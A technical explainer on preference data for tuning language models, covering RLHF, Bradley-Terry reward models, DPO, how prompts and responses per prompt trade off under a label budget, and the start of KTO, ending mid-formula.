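# Preference data for language models: how prompts, pairing, disagreement and label count shape what a tuned model learns

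## How a language model learns from preference data

Preference data for language models record which of two or more answers a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid worker, a volunteer or another language model. Developers use these data late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, to push it towards answers that people find helpful, accurate or safe. Much of the appeal is that, as Lambert argues in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, people and models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

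### What one record holds

A basic preference record contains a prompt (the instruction or question a user gives the model), two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. A well-documented dataset also records the annotator, the person or model that supplied the label.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". One response mentions the support of the user's faith, while the other says that healing takes time and leaves religion out. Different annotators will choose differently, but the labels "chosen" and "rejected" alone don't record this disagreement. The labels are also only relative, so when both responses to a maths problem are wrong, one can still be labelled "chosen".

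Real labels often start out more detailed than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia in which three to five annotators judge each pair independently. Annotators can say that either response is slightly better, better or much better, or that neither is valid, and must justify their choice in a sentence or two. The team discards any pair that an annotator marked invalid, keeps the three scores closest to each other, and drops the pair if those three lie more than two points apart. It then averages and rounds the remaining scores, treats pairs that round to zero as ties, and leaves the ties out of training. The model therefore trains on a filtered consensus, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering partly explains the high agreement between annotators in the finished dataset.

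### From example answers to a tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of this training process. It describes how a team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

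Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked four to nine responses from best to worst, which produced six to 36 pairs per prompt. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score.

In the last step, the model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored them, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. The team subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from its SFT version, because a model optimized too hard for the score starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had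 175 billion parameters.

Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so 36 pairs from one ranking carry much less information than 36 pairs from 36 different prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

Preference tuning is now usually one of several training stages. The RLHF Book, the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, describes a fully open example, Tülu 3, which was trained on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check.

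### Turning labels into scores

A label of "A over B" has to become something that a training algorithm can use. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

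The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the annotator chooses the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 1 and 0 produce the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

To train the reward model, developers minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

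loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores so that the gaps between them match the labels as closely as possible.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions: every response has one fixed true score, annotators depart from it through personal biases, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. These are strong assumptions. In the bereavement example, if religious and secular annotators were evenly split, the model would score the two responses as equally good, even though each group clearly prefers a different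 one.

In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score separately. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. Reward models get around the lack of repeated comparisons by scoring the features of a text, so a judgment of one response also affects the scores of similar ones. What a reward model can learn therefore depends on which prompts and responses the dataset contains.

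### DPO, and why the two responses share a prompt

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. It needs a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and works with the log-ratio between the two:

L(x, y) = log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) )

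Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training produces response y to prompt x, and p_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. A log-ratio of 0 means that tuning has not changed how likely the response is. At +1 it has become about 2.7 times as likely, and at −1 it has fallen to about 0.37 times its old probability. The DPO loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ( β × L(x, chosen) − β × L(x, rejected) )

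The number β controls how closely the tuned model stays to the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The quantity inside σ is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55 and a loss of about 0.60. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69. The odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of more than seven, but the loss has fallen only slightly. When β is 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires a difference of 10 between the log-ratios.

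The derivation of this loss contains a step that matters a good deal for dataset design. DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF: earn the highest average reward, minus β times the drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use a known result for the model that achieves this goal perfectly:

p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, raise them for high-reward responses, and divide by Z(x) so that everything still sums to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. It is far too expensive to compute in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

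r(x, y) = β × L(x, y) + β × log Z(x)

The reward is the sum of a term that can be computed from the two models and a term, β × log Z(x), that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. If both responses answer the same prompt, the β × log Z(x) terms cancel, which is why Z doesn't appear in the DPO loss. If the responses answer different prompts, x1 and x2, the difference includes β × ( log Z(x1) − log Z(x2) ), which is unknown and generally not zero.

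An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can go wrong. In it, β is 1, and each of two prompts has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model. The responses to prompt 1 have rewards of 2 and 0, and those to prompt 2 have rewards of 5 and 3. The optimal log-ratios are the same for both prompts, 0.57 for the better response and −1.43 for the worse, because Z absorbs the difference in reward level between the prompts. If the better response to prompt 1 (reward 2) is compared with the worse response to prompt 2 (reward 3), Bradley-Terry gives the prompt 1 response a 27% chance of winning, but the DPO formula, with the Z terms missing, gives it 88%.

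Pairing matters because ordinary DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. A developer who has only single ratings, or comparisons between responses to different prompts, needs a different loss.

A separate reward model is less restricted because it outputs r(x, y) directly. Sun and colleagues note that its training pairs do not mathematically have to share a prompt. But if they always do, the overall level of the scores for each prompt is undetermined, since adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such shifts do not change the best model under the RLHF goal. The shifts do make it risky to read much into comparisons of scores between prompts.

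### What a dataset builder decides

The builder first decides how many prompts to collect and where to get them. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers, removed near-duplicates and accepted at most 200 from any one user. Wang and colleagues sampled logs of real chatbot conversations by topic, difficulty and language.

Each prompt then needs responses. HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has two per prompt. UltraFeedback has four for each of its 64,000 prompts, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Many developers want these responses to be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model they are about to tune. Lambert regards this as important for RLHF but concedes that the need for it is not well documented.

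The form of the label determines how much preference information annotators provide in one sitting. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two datasets with different kinds of labels. In PRISM, annotators score every response from 1 to 100, while in Community Alignment they pick the best of four. Scoring four responses yields six ordered pairs, ties aside, and indicates how strong each preference is. Picking the best of four yields three pairs and no information about how the other three responses compare. Ratings can also be converted into pairs after collection. Researchers usually convert UltraFeedback's ratings by matching the top-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

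Annotators can be crowd workers, specialists with a relevant degree, or a model such as GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback. They can also be people who didn't know they were annotating. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers its labels from votes on Reddit comments (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026). A comment counts as chosen if it was posted later than the other comment in the pair but got a higher score, so its higher score can't be due to having had more time to collect votes.

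The last factor is the label budget, the number of judgements the builder can pay for. The size of a dataset depends heavily on whether it is counted in responses or in pairs. With a budget of 12,000 rated responses, a builder could cover 6,000 prompts with two responses each and obtain 6,000 pairs. The same budget spent on 3,000 prompts with four responses each yields up to 18,000 pairs, three times as many.

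### Three outcomes that can come apart

One dataset can be better than another in three quite different senses, and success in one does not guarantee the others.

The most common way to test a tuned model is on prompts similar to those in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who were absent from the training data but used the same service in much the same way. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 model 85% of the time.

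Good performance on new tasks is harder to get. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to tune a model to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. Its summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time on Reddit posts and 36% of the time on news articles. Some of that drop may be because the human-written news summaries were harder to beat. A model tuned with PPO did worse on both, falling from 57% to 26%.

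A reward model may also fit some users better than others. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. But all the annotators came from one small pool of screened contractors, so the result may not hold for a broader population. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. The values in the English responses of 21 leading models matched only 41% of the preferences that those people showed.

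### Measuring the result

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's responses to another's. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well. A win rate means little without its baseline, the model being compared against. For example, an InstructGPT model beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

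In best-of-N sampling, the developer samples N responses, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Because the language model stays unchanged, this tests the reward model separately from the tuning. It takes a lot of computation, since every query requires N responses. In the dialogue experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the gains levelled off at N = 128.

Some studies report the average reward score. This is easy, but the score's zero point is arbitrary, and if the same reward model also guided the training, a high score may show only that the tuned model has learned to exploit that reward model's errors. Reward models themselves are usually judged by accuracy, the share of fresh pairs that the model orders as the annotator did. Accuracy should be expected to fall short of 100% because annotators disagree. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on about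 73% of pairs. If that is the rate at which two random annotators agree, then a typical annotator sides with the majority on at most about 84% of pairs, and a reward model that doesn't account for who is judging cannot exceed that accuracy.

Human judges are slow and costly, so many studies use a strong language model instead. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on summaries about as often as the judges agreed with each other. But its judgments depended on how its instructions were worded. In a comparison of DPO with PPO, DPO's win rate was 58% with human judges. With GPT-4 it was 54% when the instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, which would have changed the winner.

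A judge model may favour a model trained on data that the judge, or a related model, labelled. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one small model (the students) on responses from different large models (the teachers), then had the teachers judge the students. Their leakage score measures how much each teacher inflates its own student's win rate. For example, if a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average win rate is 50%. The 60% is 20% higher than that average, and the score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

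With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and judges, the score for the small model Mistral-7B was 23.6%. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was about zero, so the effect is far from universal. In the case most relevant to preference data, where the large models supplied only the labels for DPO and not the text, the score was 5.2%. That result comes from one small model and one pair of judges. Still, many experiments on preference data draw conclusions from differences of a few points, and a bias of this size could explain some of them. Using a judge from an unrelated family of models, or a sample of human judgements, is a sensible precaution.

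### How much human preference data is public

Researchers outside the large companies depend mostly on preference data that others have released. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) reports 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs in HH-RLHF. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists 92,900 training and 86,100 validation comparisons of summaries in OpenAI's older Summarize from Feedback dataset, and 461,292 quality ratings in the volunteer-built OpenAssistant dataset. Wang and colleagues released 40,476 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons.

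Voting websites supply much of the rest. LMSYS (2023), the group that started Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with votes, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of another 140,000 from 2025. The French government runs a similar site. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, on conversations that are about 89% French. The release terms allow responses from proprietary models and some open ones to be used only for analysis and evaluation, so developers cannot train on all of the data.

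These collections contain a little over a million human comparisons in total, excluding the OpenAssistant ratings and the roughly 385,000 labels inferred from Reddit. The Tülu 3 recipe uses about as many preference pairs for a single model.

Companies hold more preference data than is public, but it is hard to say how much more. In 2023 LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, none of it public. Anthropic has published about 160,000 pairs, and the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no information on how much the company collected afterwards. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

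## More prompts or more responses per prompt

With a fixed label budget, a developer can collect two responses each to many prompts or more responses each to fewer prompts. Meta chose two responses per prompt for Llama 2 to cover as many prompts as possible, while OpenAI had labelers rank more responses per prompt for InstructGPT. Two experiments published in 2024 compared the options directly and had opposite results.

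### Fewer prompts, longer rankings

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* that adding responses worked better than adding prompts. They started from the two responses to each prompt in HH-RLHF and generated two more with Curie and Alpaca, two older language models without preference tuning. The new responses had no labels, so the team used a public reward model to score and rank all four, replacing the human labels on the original two.

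From this material the team cut three datasets with 48,000 rated responses each: 24,000 prompts with two responses, 16,000 with three, and 12,000 with four. It tuned two base models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, using either SFT on the top-ranked response alone or Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which adds a comparison loss to SFT. This loss trains the model to make the best response more likely than all the others, then the second-best more likely than those below it, and so on.

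A second reward model then scored the tuned models' responses to test prompts. For OPT-1.3B tuned with PRO, the average score was 53.78 with two responses per prompt, 54.67 with three and 55.30 with four. The team repeated the comparison with the larger model, with SFT, with an eighth of the data, and separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Four responses per prompt scored higher than two in all twelve comparisons, by 1.25 to 2.43 points. GPT-4 compared the LLaMA-7B models' responses in both orders and also preferred the models trained on longer rankings.

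The GPT-4 check is important because the reward model that ranked the training data and the one that scored the results both come from the OpenAssistant project. A language model tuned to score well on one will probably score well on the other.

It isn't clear, though, that the extra comparisons produced the gain. SFT trains only on the top-ranked response, yet its scores rose by an average of 1.7 points across both base models and both dataset sizes when the number of responses per prompt went from two to four. PRO's scores rose by 2.0. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so most of the improvement may come from giving the model a better example to imitate.

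### What an equal budget means

Song and colleagues counted their budget in rated responses. In other units the three designs are far from equal:

| Design | Rated responses | Comparisons needed to sort them, at most | Implied pairs | Score (OPT-1.3B, PRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 prompts × 2 responses | 48,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 53.78 |
| 16,000 prompts × 3 responses | 48,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 54.67 |
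| 12,000 prompts × 4 responses | 48,000 | 60,000 | 72,000 | 55.30 |

Four responses form six pairs, but an annotator who compares two at a time needs at most five comparisons to rank them. A builder who pays per comparison would still spend up to two and a half times as much on the last design as on the first.

Whether more prompts or more responses per prompt are better can depend on how the budget is counted. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) studied the same trade-off for test sets, with the goal that a reward model's accuracy on the test set should predict how well a language model would do after optimization against that reward model. With the number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. The team then counted the budget in pairwise comparisons instead, and simulated an annotator who sorts the responses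 and sometimes makes mistakes. Under best-of-N sampling, more responses per prompt still helped, but the benefit faded quickly as their number grew. Under PPO, they no longer had a significant advantage.

Datasets can also be measured by the annotators' time they required. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two responses, and 455 seconds when they also marked passages they disliked. The team built an additional training pair from each disliked passage, so 9% more time yielded 10.4 pairs on average instead of one. Most of the time evidently went into reading and thinking about the responses. If that is typical, the number of pairs is a very poor measure of how much annotator time a dataset took.

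Song and colleagues' own result, however, holds whether dataset size is measured in prompts, responses or pairs. Another of their datasets has 3,000 prompts with four responses each, which makes 12,000 rated responses and 18,000 implied pairs. OPT-1.3B tuned on it with PRO scored 54.19, compared with 53.78 from 24,000 prompts with two responses each, even though the first dataset is smaller in every column of the table. The same is true for SFT and for LLaMA-7B. The tuned models probably did better because Curie and Alpaca supplied responses that the reward models scored highly, and the models learned to imitate them. An annotator's ranking of two extra responses per prompt is unlikely to make up for having one-eighth as many prompts. Every run also lasted 4,000 training steps, so the models had more passes over the small datasets than over the large ones.

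### Measuring the variety of prompts

Song and colleagues suspected that the number of prompts is a poor measure of their variety, because later prompts often repeat earlier ones. They proposed this measure instead:

d = (distinct N-grams / all N-grams) × m^p

An N-gram is a run of N consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), and the team used runs of two. The number of prompts is m, and the exponent p, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each further prompt count for less. The team set p to 0.5 for HH-RLHF by judgement, although it also described a search procedure for finding the best value. For 12,000 prompts, d was 18.86. Dividing that by the square root of 12,000, about 110, shows that roughly 17% of the two-token sequences in those prompts were distinct.

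To test the measure, the team tuned models on 24 datasets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, with two to four responses per prompt, and fitted straight lines to the scores. For OPT-1.3B with PRO, the mean squared error was 0.000028 when the line used d and about four times as large, 0.00012, when it used the number of prompts. With SFT, the error for d was even smaller.

This support is weaker than it looks. The scores rise more and more slowly as prompts are added, so any measure that flattens out similarly will fit a straight line better than the raw count does. The larger datasets also contained the smaller ones, and all came from the same source, so d grew along with m. The team did not report a comparison with the square root of m alone, which would show whether the N-grams contribute anything.

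A second test held the number of prompts constant. The team added 6,000 prompts to an initial 6,000, either at random or by choosing those that shared the fewest N-grams with a small sample of the existing ones. The second method raised d from 18.86 to 19.75. Scores rose in five of six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.87 points, and fell by 0.44 in the sixth, for an average gain of about 0.25. Song and colleagues attributed the drop to normal fluctuation, but fluctuation of that size could also explain most of the gains.

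### More questions win in maths

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion about reward models. Their training set had 11,000 maths questions. In one series of runs, they used every question and raised the number of sampled solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and raised the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. The two series can therefore be compared at equal size. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each make 55,000 training examples, as do 1,375 questions with 40 each.

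The language model GLM4-9B-chat then wrote either four or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, and the reward model picked one. At equal data size, reward models trained on more questions consistently picked better solutions, and their lead was larger with 64 solutions than with four. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

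In this experiment, Hou and colleagues trained their reward models on maths as classifiers, with each solution labelled right or wrong. The fortieth response in a ranking adds 39 new comparisons, whereas the fortieth solution here adds only one label to a question for which the reward model has already seen 39. A program can often produce these labels by checking the final answer, so suitable questions are scarce rather than annotators' time.

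More prompts were much less useful when Hou and colleagues tuned the language model itself. They ran PPO on more than 200,000 prompts and tested the model along the way. The reward rose throughout, but performance on maths and coding benchmarks improved quickly at first and then barely changed. They therefore recommend as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model, and a moderate number of good ones for the language model.

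The plateau doesn't prove that the later prompts were worthless, because as the model saw more prompts, it also went through more updates and drifted further from its starting point. The team suspects inaccuracies in the reward model, and if they are right, a better one might have made the later prompts useful.

### How far the prompts can be cut

*Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) varies the number of responses per prompt, N, from two to 128 in a single experiment. The total number of rated responses was fixed at twice the number of prompts in the full set, so doubling N halved the number of prompts used. The annotator, again a public reward model, scored the N responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became one preference pair for DPO. The table gives the win rates of the tuned Mistral-7B models against the same model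 before DPO, as judged by Eurus, another reward model. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, and the other two columns use parts of HH-RLHF.

| Share of prompts used | Responses rated per prompt | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 1/4 | 8 | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| 1/64 | 128 | 52.9% | not tested | not tested |

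Halving the number of prompts did not worsen results. The small improvements are hard to tell from chance, since results on AlpacaFarm varied by about a point between runs. With 1/64 of the prompts, most of the benefit of DPO disappeared, and the win rate was only 50.2% when measured with a second judge, PairRM.

With the quarter-size datasets, the win rate on harmlessness fell by about four points, or three according to PairRM. On helpfulness it rose by a point and a half according to Eurus and stayed flat according to PairRM. Jinnai and Honda hypothesize that a model can learn helpfulness from a small set of very good examples but needs a wide range of middling-quality examples to learn harmlessness. Harmlessness did benefit from longer rankings in Song and colleagues' experiment, but their equal-budget designs always used at least half of the prompts.

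Part of the loss at 1/64 comes from using only one pair per prompt, however many responses the annotator rates. Cutting the prompts by a factor of 64 therefore cuts the training pairs by the same factor. A method that used the whole ranking of 128 responses might have lost less. But Jinnai and Honda also assumed that rating 128 responses takes 64 times as much work as rating two, which they acknowledge favors long rankings because people find longer lists harder to rank.

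Their own method, Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO), avoids much of the trade-off. Generating responses costs much less than having people judge them, so AEPO keeps every prompt, generates 128 responses to each, and sends only two to the annotator. A program chooses the pair with the highest combined score for similarity to the other candidates, which is a rough sign of quality, and difference from each other. On AlpacaFarm this raised the win rate from 57.1% to 60.3%, and on harmlessness from 68.3% to 71.6%. On helpfulness, the two judges disagreed about whether AEPO was better than choosing the two responses at random.

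Considering the difference between the two responses was essential. When the program considered only similarity to the other candidates, the AlpacaFarm win rate was 55.3%, lower than with random pairs. Rating all 128 responses to every prompt raised it to 67.3% but required 64 times as many labels. AEPO achieved about a third of that improvement over random pairs without any additional labels. Other methods choose responses by how uncertain a reward model is about them.

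### More pairs from the same prompts

Builders who already have several responses per prompt can enlarge a dataset for free by forming more pairs from them. The Tülu 3 team did this with UltraFeedback, which normally supplies one pair for each of its 64,000 prompts, and obtained datasets of 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The larger one contains nearly all of the six possible pairs per prompt.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the largest dataset performed about as well on average as the smallest, with slightly worse results on reading comprehension, school maths and chat. The sixfold increase came entirely from pairing the same rated responses in new ways. This is a further reason to doubt that the 72,000 implied pairs in Song and colleagues' four-response design explain its advantage over the design with 24,000.

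Several benchmark scores rose noticeably when the Tülu 3 team added new prompts to a dataset in which every pair had its own prompt. Prompts that the model hadn't seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, although the best mix contained both. The final 8-billion-parameter model learned from 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model from 334,302, far fewer than the 1 million that the RLHF Book gives for the recipe.

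The developers of the Ling models went further and generated new responses to existing prompts, sampling with different amounts of randomness. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that DPO results declined slightly and concludes that varied, unique prompts are more worthwhile. It gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much weight this deserves. Neither team held the total budget fixed. Both tested whether more data on the same prompts helps at all, which is an easier test to pass than whether it helps more than new prompts, and both found that it did not help.

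New prompts help DPO only up to a point. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, found that performance did not rise steadily with the amount of preference data. It chose its mix of prompts within a set data budget and treated dataset size as another setting to tune.

The choice of prompts can also matter more than their number. In one experiment in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), a model trained on a selected tenth of the prompts outperformed one trained on the full dataset, even when the second model was at its best, after about 64% of the data. The selected prompts had the highest preference variance, which measures how much a reward model's preferences between sampled responses differ from pair to pair. But He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, got better results from prompts whose responses received similar scores. Their measure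 was different, since they scored responses from a mixed pool of models, where a wide spread may simply mean that a weak model answered badly. Even so, there is no agreed rule for recognising a valuable prompt in advance.

### How fast the returns diminish

A mathematical account of how much preference data can achieve comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They prove an upper limit on how far tuning can raise the average true reward:

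gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, and K is how far the tuned model may drift from its starting point. Here p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt, and it represents how useful labels collected for one prompt are for another. It is unrelated to the exponent p in the N-gram measure.

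M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM on average are suitable answers to a new prompt. At best, the labels identify the highest-reward response among those 2pM. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of n responses typically has a reward about σ × √(2 log n) above the average. Substituting 2pM for n gives the part of the limit that depends on the data.

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. When drift is not the constraint, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 10% if every response suits every prompt, and by about 25% if only one response in a thousand does.

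To test whether real training follows this curve, the team took 1,000 prompts from LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations and sampled 600 responses to each. It split each prompt's responses into 300 separate pairs and used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label them. It then trained much smaller reward models on increasingly large portions of the data. A curve based on the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The team enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment measures the value of more prompts but doesn't compare it with the value of more responses per prompt.

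To prove that a model can get close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues take a small group of about √(2M) responses and compare every response with every other, which uses all M comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the group has about 775 responses, whereas separate pairs would cover 600,000. For very large datasets, the concentrated design still comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit. So in this idealised setting, it makes only a modest difference whether a builder spreads comparisons out or concentrates them.

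But the setting leaves out generalization, the main reason for wanting varied prompts. In this setting, each response has an independent reward, so a label on one response provides no information about a similar one. Real reward models do learn from similarities between texts, and they plausibly learn features that generalize better when the prompts are more varied.

### The same trade-off in reinforcement learning

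Most 2026 tests of this trade-off concern the reinforcement-learning stage, where the budget is computing time and no annotator is involved. The results therefore apply only partly to preference labels, but they help explain when a second or an eighth response to the same prompt is useful.

A simple statistical argument favours more prompts. In an error bound from *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), the sampling error for n prompts with k responses each is proportional to √(1/n) + √(1/(nk)). If the total number of responses, nk, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, while the first shrinks as n grows. One response per prompt is therefore best. The answer changes if each new prompt has a processing cost of its own:

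best k = (cost of a prompt / cost of a response)^(2/3), or 1 if that is larger

If processing a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best. Annotators do similar upfront work when they must read a long conversation before judging the first response to it. The derivation doesn't cover preference labels, but the same reasoning would favour more responses per prompt when prompts are long or hard to obtain.

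*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that the training signal was less noisy with one response to each of many prompts than with eight responses to each of an eighth as many prompts. This agrees with the simple argument. However, both versions used an estimate of each prompt's average reward that had been calculated beforehand from eight other responses to that prompt.

Many training methods have no such estimate. They judge a response against the average for the other responses to the same prompt, so a single response has nothing to be compared with. This probably explains the opposite result in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026). Using eight responses to each of 32 prompts per training step, rather than one response to each of 256, raised the share of correct answers on maths tests by 1 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model and the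 dataset.

For easy problems and a fixed batch of 8,192 responses, the *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends more prompts when training is short and more responses per prompt when it is long. A later study, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), found the two roughly interchangeable after retuning the other training settings. It suggests that using many responses per prompt looks good partly because of hard problems. A prompt provides no signal if every response to it is wrong, and this happens less often when there are more responses.

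In Hou and colleagues' PPO runs, most of the benefit came from the first few additional responses. With their smaller reward model, the average over five benchmarks was 50.7 before PPO, 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. Sixteen responses took four times as much compute to generate as four, and made the model noticeably worse on a test of general chat quality.

### What could explain the disagreement

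The two experiments from 2024 tested different ranges. Song and colleagues compared two, three and four responses per prompt, while Hou and colleagues started at five and went up to 40. Jinnai and Honda's results connect the two ranges, showing no loss at four responses per prompt, a loss on one of three tasks at eight, and a large loss at 128. Collecting a few responses per prompt and spending the rest of the budget on new prompts is consistent with all three results.

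The studies also differ in what an additional response adds. For Song and colleagues, it was often a better text to imitate, because it came from a different model. For Hou and colleagues, it was another right or wrong solution to a question already in the data. In the Tülu 3 experiment, the additional pairs contained no new text and gave no benefit. A builder whose current responses are poor has more to gain from better ones than a builder who can only draw more samples from the same model.

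Whether more prompts or more responses per prompt work better probably depends partly on the type of task, although no experiment isolates this effect. Different maths questions require different methods, so a reward model trained on 40 solutions to one problem may still score solutions to the next one poorly. Harmlessness also seems to need a broad range of prompts, if Jinnai and Honda's result holds up, but their helpfulness result still held with a quarter of the prompts.

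None of these comparisons between prompts and responses used human annotators; the labels all came from reward models, GPT-4 or automatic checks. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its ranking of eight responses is as consistent as its choice between two. People may well be less reliable when ranking eight, which would strengthen the case for more prompts. But they have to read each prompt only once however many responses follow it, which favours longer rankings. A builder who plans to pay human annotators would do well to time them on both kinds of task first.

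## Single ratings instead of pairs

Ordinary DPO needs pairs of responses, so it can't use a lot of feedback that is easy to collect. Chatbot users often rate one answer at a time, and a program that checks a maths answer or runs tests on code also produces one result per response.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss that needs only a prompt, a response and a label of good or bad. They expected a model to learn less from each label than from a comparison, and hoped to make up the difference with more data. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO even without the extra data.

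### How the KTO loss works

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO applies this idea to the log-ratio L(x, y) from DPO, which measures how much more or less likely tuning has made a response. It compares the log-ratio with a reference point, z0:

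good response: loss = w_good × ( 1 − σ( β × ( L(x, y) − z0 ) ) )

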